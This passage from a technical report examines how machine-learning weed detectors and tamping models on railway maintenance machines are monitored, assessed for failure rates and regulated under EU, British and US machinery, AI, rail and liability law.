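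**Blocked commands** are requests that an interlock refused. A rise in their number may mean that more plants are growing beside streams or that the new model makes more false detections. A sudden fall to zero also needs investigation, because the location check may have stopped working and the nozzles may then be spraying where they should be closed.

**Missed targets found on inspection** are counted by people who check pictures or walk along the track. This is the only one of the four measurements that directly counts the weeds the model failed to find.

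**Changes in the images** include shifts in brightness, sharpness, the amount of green or the model's scores. Software can track these changes, known as drift, without knowing which detections are correct. Naveed and colleagues note that the correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so operators use drift as a substitute. The substitute is imperfect because darker pictures may do no harm, while a new plant that resembles ballast could lower the detection rate without visibly changing the average picture.

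A missed weed leaves the same record as clean ballast. To find misses, someone has to check a sample of the pictures that the model marked as empty, as in shadow running.

For example, a train detects 5,000 weeds in one run and marks 50,000 pictures as empty. Staff check 1,000 of those pictures at random and find one weed in each of six. That suggests about 300 missed weeds and a detection rate of 5,000/5,300, or 94%, assuming all the detections were correct. Because the estimate depends on only six pictures, the true rate could plausibly be from 88% to 98%.

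Checking pictures that scored just below the threshold would find more missed weeds per hour, but it would overlook those with very low scores, so the random sample is still necessary. The staff should not see the model's scores, which could influence their judgement. They also need to inspect some of the track itself, because a picture taken through a muddy lens may not show the weed at all.

Monitoring can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During deployment, its users found that it could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, and the team then revised its hazard analysis. A spraying system could make a similar error by detecting a large plant but outlining only half of it. A count of detected plants would not reveal this error.

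### Estimating failures by situation

A component's average failure rate can hide poor performance in bad weather or on rare plants. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating the failure probability separately for each situation, such as rain at night, and updating the estimates as new results arrive.

If the component has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, the standard settings give:

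- estimated success rate = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Before there are any results, the estimated success rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. The uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate, but it is not a margin of error. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, for example, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. CUBICS then weights the situations by how often they occur to produce an overall estimate.

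Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles across eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained less certain for rare situations. The simulation used the same assumptions as the calculation, so this result shows that the calculation works when those assumptions hold.

They then trained a YOLO detector on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 road images, and counted how many of the labelled people it found in the 10,000 validation images.

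| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The estimated failure probability is about 35% on a clear day and 75% in fog at dawn or dusk. The foggy scenes barely affect the pooled figure because they included only 22 of the 24,650 people. CUBICS combined the situations and produced the same overall detection rate as the pooled calculation, 65.3%, but with 21 times the uncertainty.

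The foggy result is already enough evidence to restrict the detector's use in fog. If the 22 results were independent, the true detection rate would plausibly lie between about 8% and 45%, well below the rate on a clear day. Herd and colleagues use the result as an example of performance that appears adequate but needs more testing. More tests would narrow the range, but a detection rate in this range does not appear adequate.

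The success rate assumed at the start matters when data is scarce. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the foggy estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%, but changed the clear-day estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Wrong weather labels are a more serious problem. When the team relabeled clear-day results as foggy, the detector appeared better in fog than it was.

CUBICS also treats results within a situation as independent and equally important, but several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same picture, and missing a nearby person is worse than missing a distant one. It gives old results as much weight as new ones, so years of good performance can hide a recent decline. The overall estimate leaves out any situation that nobody has defined.

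A railway would soon run short of data. Two kinds of ballast, wet or dry track, day or night, four seasons and three regions make 96 situations. If staff label 2,400 plants, that is an average of 25 per situation, and some situations may have none. The railway would have to merge situations it expects to be similar, and start new counts after retraining the model.

The experiment used images that people had already labelled, so every missed person was known. A working train has no such labels, so without inspections CUBICS would receive no record of missed weeds and would overestimate the detection rate in every situation.

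## Legal requirements and approval

In the European Union, a spraying train comes under two branches of law, one for the vehicle and one for the equipment it carries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation for short, excludes means of transport on rail networks but covers machinery mounted on them. According to recital 17, this is because the Regulation deals with the risks of what a machine does, not with the risks of transport. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot override an article.)

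The train's wheels, brakes and couplings therefore come under rail law. The pump, valves and nozzles come under machinery law, as do the camera and computer that control them. A tamper's slow movement from sleeper to sleeper is harder to classify, because the vehicle is moving as part of its work. Most of the accidents described earlier involved a moving vehicle, so a manufacturer should cover this movement in its machinery risk assessment and not leave it to rail approval. The Machinery Regulation would cover the whole of a driverless road-repair robot that has no road-vehicle approval, except for the risks of driving on public roads.

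The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed from 14 January. Until then, Directive 2006/42/EC applies. It treats rail vehicles in the same way but has no specific rules for learned models. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers have no transitional phase in which they can choose between the two laws. Machines that reached the market lawfully under the Directive can stay on sale after the changeover.

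### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a control loop

Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements. Its general rules for control systems apply whether or not a machine contains a learned model. Hardware faults, control logic errors and foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations. The annex sets no failure rates, so manufacturers usually take them from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU has officially referenced. A product that follows these standards is presumed to comply.

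Several of the European Union's requirements bear directly on the machines in this report:

| Requirement in Annex III | Consequence for a maintenance machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command | A security check must not reject a genuine "close" command |
| Neither the machine nor its operator may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase | Crews must not be able to make a person detector less sensitive to avoid false stops |
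| Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard | A machine under remote supervision must reach its safe state without the link |
| The design should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration | A manufacturer cannot simply rely on someone watching a screen for a whole shift |
| Users must be able to test the safety functions, where applicable | A railway can ask for a test mode and instructions |

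The section on protection against corruption covers accidents and attacks. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for compliance. The machine must be able to show which safety-related software it is running, and must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

Control systems must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep data on their safety-related decisions for one year. Both records serve only to show an authority that the machine complies, so a railway that wants logs for accident investigations should require them in its contract.

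An authority can request the source code if this is necessary to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. This definition covers the rules in a nozzle controller but not the millions of numbers in a neural network. If sensor data controls a machine's safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must also describe, where appropriate, the data, testing and validation. An inspector would probably learn more from that description than from the code.

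#### Sprayers

Machines that apply herbicide have extra requirements, which are the only ones in Annex III that protect the environment. The manufacturer must assess the risk of unintended exposure and test each type of machine. The herbicide must reach the target area with minimal losses elsewhere, and the operator must be able to stop spraying immediately. The machine must also prevent losses while spraying is off. The Regulation sets no time limit for this, so it is unclear whether the five seconds of dripping in the 2016 inspection guidance is acceptable.

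The Regulation does not define "target area" either. If it means the whole width of the track, a nozzle that sprays bare ballast wastes herbicide but still hits the target. If it means only the individual plants, that spray misses the target, so the false actuation rate matters for legal compliance. These rules would probably not apply to a hot-water train like the Swiss one used in the EU, because hot water is not a plant protection product.

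#### Machines without an operator

Annex III has further rules for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machinery that can perform all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A driverless repair robot could fit this definition, but a spraying train with a driver does not. Autonomous machinery must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, and it must do both if the risk assessment requires it. Railways can rarely enclose a work site completely, so they would mostly need detection.

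The European Union also requires a "supervisory function" for such machines where relevant. This function is for remote, non-permanent surveillance, so it does not cover a person riding on a spraying train. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position and state, and not, for example, to open a single nozzle or correct a tamping plan. The machine must not operate while the function is inactive, and its own control system must perform the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders.

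One sentence in these rules allows the supervisor's actions, including stopping the machine, only when the supervisor can see the working area and the protective devices are operational. Taken literally, this means a supervisor whose video had failed could not stop the machine. Designers can avoid this problem by making the machine stop by itself if the video or a protective device fails.

### Outside assessment and frozen models

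Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, including tampers and sprayers. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions. Under Part A, a notified body (an outside assessor that a member state has approved for the task) must check safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If a machine has such a safety system built in, the notified body must check that system but not the rest of the machine. A weed detector with no safety function falls outside both categories, even if it keeps learning in use.

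Developers usually freeze a model after training, so it stays the same until someone installs a new version. The European Union's text supports both the view that a frozen person detector has "self-evolving behaviour" and the view that it does not.

On the narrow reading, it does not, because a frozen model cannot change itself. Recital 55 excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and that developers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. If the manufacturer retrains the model every year, the change in behaviour comes from the manufacturer.

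The broad reading relies on the purpose of the rule. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen neural network has at least the first two. It is also doubtful whether anyone "programmed" a network whose behaviour came from examples. The narrow reading would also leave almost nothing in the category. The ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety allows models that can affect safety to learn only during development, and few manufacturers would want a person detector that keeps learning beside a working tamper.

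The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, although the reasons for the rule favor the broad one. Courts have not been able to decide between them because the requirement does not apply until January 2027.

The answer matters less for a detector that its maker sells separately. Part B of Annex I includes protective devices that detect people, and manufacturers can assess these themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. No harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Regulation, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

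| Learned person detector | Sold separately | Built in by the machine's manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as self-evolving | Outside assessment | Outside assessment of that system |
| Does not count | Outside assessment, until suitable harmonised standards exist | Manufacturer's own assessment |

The dispute therefore matters most when a tamper manufacturer develops a person detector that is frozen after training and builds it into its own machine. On the narrow reading, the manufacturer could put it into service without any outside check. A railway can avoid relying on either reading by asking for an independent assessment in the contract.

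### The 2026 amendment to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, while the laws in Section B must incorporate the requirements themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which already included the directive on rail interoperability.

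The European Commission must now add AI-specific requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can block. These must apply by August 2, 2028, and must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, and its rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

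These requirements will apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component (or itself a product under the Machinery Regulation) and the product must be assessed by a third party. The dispute about frozen models affects the second condition. If a built-in frozen person detector needs no outside assessment, it may not be high-risk, and the new AI requirements might not apply to it either.

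### Applying the definition to three models

The first condition depends on the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which the European Union rewrote in the amendment. Under the new Article 3(14), a component qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property
- its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

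Recital 7 concentrates on the first of these, stating that an AI system intended only for purposes such as automation or performance does not fulfil a safety function. The article also includes components that are dangerous when they fail, so a supplier cannot assume from the recital alone that every working function is exempt.

The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience and similar purposes. The new Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, but unlike Article 3(14), it does not mention property.

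| Model | Is its purpose to prevent harm? | Could its failure cause harm? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weed detector that opens a nozzle | No | Only if the protection of people depends on it | Probably not |
| Tamping model that positions the tines | Partly, if it is meant to avoid obstacles | Yes, the tines could cut a cable or possibly hit a person | Probably |
| Person detector that stops the tines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

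Track workers need an interlock to protect them from the sprayer, because both correct and false weed detections could open a nozzle beside them. If the train has an interlock, their safety does not depend on the model's accuracy, so there is less reason to treat the weed detector as a safety component. The case for exemption is weaker for a sprayer without one.

The tamping model is the hardest to classify. If its failure could cut a cable but not hurt anyone, Article 3(14) includes it because a cable is property. A manufacturer could argue that paragraph 1a then excludes it as automation, and that paragraph 1b does not reverse the exclusion because nobody's health is at risk. But avoiding obstacles is arguably a safety-related task, in which case paragraph 1a would not apply. If the tines could also hit a person, paragraph 1b covers the model even if paragraph 1a would otherwise exclude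 it.

The definition also leaves unclear whether other protections count. An operator who confirms each placement might catch the model's error, so a manufacturer could argue that the error alone endangers nobody. That argument would be risky if operators confirm each placement in a fraction of a second.

A device that only protects a stream is not a safety component, because neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation mentions the environment in its definition of the term. The automatic shut-off near water on the British trains would probably not qualify in the EU, unless its failure could contaminate drinking water or damage property. The shut-off appears to work from a map rather than a learned model, so the AI Act may not apply to it anyway. The Machinery Regulation's rules for sprayers still require the manufacturer to keep herbicide out of the stream.

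The AI Act imposes few obligations for a weed detector that is not high-risk. The main one, in Article 4, requires suppliers and users to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### Real-world testing

A manufacturer may need to test a high-risk system on a working railway before it can show that the system complies. The new Article 60a lets member states allow such tests for products covered by the laws in Section B, including machinery and rail vehicles. The state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the manufacturer must then agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The European Union also requires the authorities to remove practical obstacles, including procedural rules on access to public infrastructure, which could help a developer who needs time on a busy line.

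Article 60a adopts most of the AI Act's conditions for real-world tests. One of them limits a test to six months, with a possible extension of another six. Without the extension, the test may be too short for a person detector that has to work in every season.

It leaves out the condition that people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A physical machine could rarely meet that condition, since withdrawing the tines from a severed cable does not repair it. The omission makes tests of such machines possible but removes a protection, so the test plan should limit the first trials to places where a mistake would do little damage.

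Tests must still comply with the relevant machinery or rail law. A trial of an ordinary weed detector would not need Article 60a if the model is not high-risk.

### Simplification or gap

The argument for moving machinery to Section B is that two laws could otherwise cover the same component. A tamper with a person detector trained by machine learning would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, each with its own guidance and standards. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should now not need separate assessments of the AI component and the complete machine. Machinery rules can also cover stopping distances and moving tools, which a general AI law does not.

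Critics can point to a gap of more than 18 months, from January 20, 2027 to August 2, 2028, when the Machinery Regulation will apply without the AI-specific requirements. The amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to August 2028. But if the Commission misses its deadline, the amendment does not make the AI Act's requirements apply directly to machines in the meantime.

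A more lasting gap could come from what the delegated acts do not have to include. The European Union's list of rules that they must reflect omits two parts of the AI Act that would be useful to a railway:

- Article 25 requires a written agreement in which the supplier of a model gives the maker of a high-risk system the information and technical access it needs.
- Article 26 gives the organisation using a high-risk system duties such as assigning competent people to oversee it.

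Other laws already cover some of this by requiring employers to train people who use dangerous machines. The general requirements in Annex III also apply during those 18 months, so a manufacturer still cannot lawfully sell a machine with a dangerous control system. But inspectors will have no AI-specific rule for judging the images used to train a person detector. EUROGIP concludes that the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain and how well they suit machines.

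### Rail approval in the EU

A machine that complies with machinery law still needs the railway's own safety process. Implementing Regulation (EU) 402/2013 sets out a common safety method for technical, operational and organisational changes. The organisation making the change is called the proposer. If the change affects safety, the proposer decides whether it is significant by considering six things:

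1. how serious the consequences of a failure could be
2. how new the technology is, both to the industry and to the organisation
3. how complex the change is
4. whether the railway can monitor the change and intervene
5. whether the railway can reverse it
6. whether recent smaller changes add up to something significant.

Letting a tamper act without the operator's confirmation would probably be a significant change, because a failure could kill someone and the technology is new. Automating nozzles that a train's crew used to trigger by hand is a less clear case. The sixth criterion is useful for learned models, because ten small updates might each seem unimportant but together could produce a very different machine.

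If the change is significant, the proposer identifies the hazards and has to show that each risk is acceptable. The proposer can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that is already acceptably safe, or estimate the risk directly. A new spraying train can be compared with the older, manually triggered train. A machine-learning system that detects people has no obvious equivalent, so its developer would probably have to estimate the risk directly.

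The method includes design targets for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident. For an accident that typically affects very few people but kills at least one, the target is no more than one failure in 10 million operating hours, which equals the upper limit of PL e, the strictest performance level. For an accident with many victims, the target is no more than one failure in a billion hours. The person detector in the earlier example, which missed one approach every 100 hours, would fail 100,000 times as often as the first target allows.

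An independent assessment body then reviews the work, but the proposer remains responsible and declares that it has controlled the risks. The proposer, which is the organisation that wants the change, also judges whether the change is significant. If it decides that the change is not significant, it only has to document that decision, and no assessment body reviews the project.

Rail vehicles also need an authorisation under Directive (EU) 2016/797. The European Union Agency for Railways grants it for vehicles that will run in several countries, and a national authority can grant it for those that will run in only one. The applicant must show that the vehicle meets the EU's technical specifications and is compatible with the network. For track maintenance machines, the specification covers travelling but not working, so an authorisation is not evidence that a tamper's model can recognise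 a cable at the work site.

### Britain

Great Britain still uses the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which are based on the old EU directive. They treat rail vehicles and mounted machinery in the same way but have no category for self-evolving systems. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. EU machinery law applies in Northern Ireland. A supplier selling in both places should check how Great Britain will treat machines built to the new EU Regulation after January 2027.

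British law kept the common safety method after the UK left the EU. Infrastructure managers and train operators also need a safety management system, which the regulator, ORR, reviews before granting them a certificate or authorisation.

Employers also have a general duty under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable. This can require more than product certification does. If an inexpensive interlock would stop a sprayer from wetting track workers, the railway would have to justify not fitting it, even if the sprayer met every product rule. The duty can also cover a learned model, although it does not mention AI, but it gives manufacturers little guidance on how much evidence is enough.

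### The United States

The United States has no general approval procedure for maintenance machines before sale. Instead, federal railroad rules in Part 214 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations cover the machines' equipment and how railroads use the machines. Part 214 defines a roadway maintenance machine broadly as a powered device for maintaining, building or inspecting railway infrastructure.

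The railroad's safety programme must cover operator training, communication with nearby workers, maximum speeds, and the spacing between machines and between machines and people. The rules set no single distance for this spacing, so each railroad has to choose its own. Machine parts, which would include a robotic arm, must stay clear of trains on adjacent tracks, and the programme must include specific instructions if they may come within four feet (1.2 m) of the adjacent rail.

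New on-track machines must have effective brakes, a horn and an alarm that sounds automatically when they change direction. The operator must check the machine before each shift. In the fatal North Carolina accident described earlier, the change-of-direction alarm was not working, a hazard the rules already covered.

These rules are written for machines that a person operates. They don't include a test for person detectors or require a machine to stop automatically when someone is in its path. A railroad could therefore meet the equipment rules with a tamper whose camera model misses half the workers, as long as the other protections are in place.

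Herbicide comes under a different law. The Environmental Protection Agency approves each product's label, and it is illegal to use the product in a way that conflicts with the label. If the label prohibits spraying over water, doing so is illegal whether a person or a model opens the nozzle. Spraying that reaches water can also require a permit under the Clean Water Act.

### Who answers for what

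EU law divides responsibility by role, and one organisation can have several roles.

| Role | Main responsibility | Example for a spraying train |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Designing and assessing the machine, and correcting unsafe products after sale | Showing that the nozzles close when they should |
| Integrator | The same duties for the complete machine that it assembles | Checking that the camera's delay matches the valve's |
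| Operator | Using and maintaining the machine within its instructions, and training the crew | Keeping to the permitted speed and wind limits |
| Infrastructure manager | Controlling risks on its network, including those that contractors bring | Keeping track workers away and providing correct locations |

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a company that combines a camera, a model and a sprayer and sells the result under its own name is the manufacturer of that machine. The regulation has no separate category for integrators. The company must assess how the parts interact, which no single supplier can do. A railway that builds a machine for its own use in the EU, such as a spraying train, is also a manufacturer and has the same duties.

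A supplier that sells only a weed-detection model may have no duties under the Regulation, since the model is neither a machine nor a safety component. The integrator should therefore use the contract to obtain test results, a list of known weaknesses and notice of updates. Software that performs a safety function counts as a safety component when its maker sells it separately, so its supplier does have duties.

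Several parties can contribute to the same accident. Suppose herbicide reaches a stream because the infrastructure manager supplied an old map, the operator ignored a warning that it had expired, and the manufacturer let the train spray anyway. Each could have prevented the accident, but one party's mistake does not by itself make another legally responsible. The contract should therefore state who updates the map, who approves a new model and who can order the machine to stop.

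A separate EU law, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), covers compensation for harm caused by defective products. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control. A child injured by drifting herbicide could claim under the Directive if a defective machine caused the injury. A railway could not use it to claim for a broken sleeper, because the Directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The railway would have to rely on its contract or national law.

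### Substantial modification

Someone who changes a machine enough can become its manufacturer in law, and then has to assess it and declare that it complies. The European Union calls this a substantial modification. All of these conditions must hold:

- The change happens after the machine has reached the market or entered service, and it can be physical or digital.
- The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
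- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes new protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require a change to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The supplier retrains the weed detector as planned in its original risk assessment | No, because the manufacturer foresaw the change |
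| The railway raises the weed-detection threshold and more weeds survive | No, because the risk has not increased |
| A contractor adds automatic nozzles to a manually triggered train | Possibly, if they create a risk that needs new protective devices |
| A railway lets a camera model cancel the stop signal from a laser scanner | Probably, because it weakens the protection of people and changes the safety control system |

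A manufacturer cannot exempt every future version just by writing that it plans to update the software. Under Recital 32, the risk assessment should cover foreseen updates, which is difficult if nobody knows how the next model will behave. A more credible plan would state what may change, which tests each version must pass and which limits stay fixed.

The definition of a substantial modification also leaves a gap. Suppose a railway replaces a tamper's obstacle-detection model with its own, and the new model misses more cables. The manufacturer did not plan the change, and it increases a risk, but the remedy may be a better model rather than a new guard or protective device. The change might then not count as a substantial modification, though employment law and the common safety method would still apply.

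Rail law has different thresholds for change. Under the common safety method, the proposer considers whether a change is significant, and a vehicle may need a new authorisation if the change could reduce its overall safety. A heavier spray boom might need a new authorisation because it affects the vehicle's weight and clearance, while a retrained tamping model might be significant without affecting how the vehicle travels. The railway has to check each change separately under machinery and rail law, because a change that falls below the threshold in one may still exceed it in the other.
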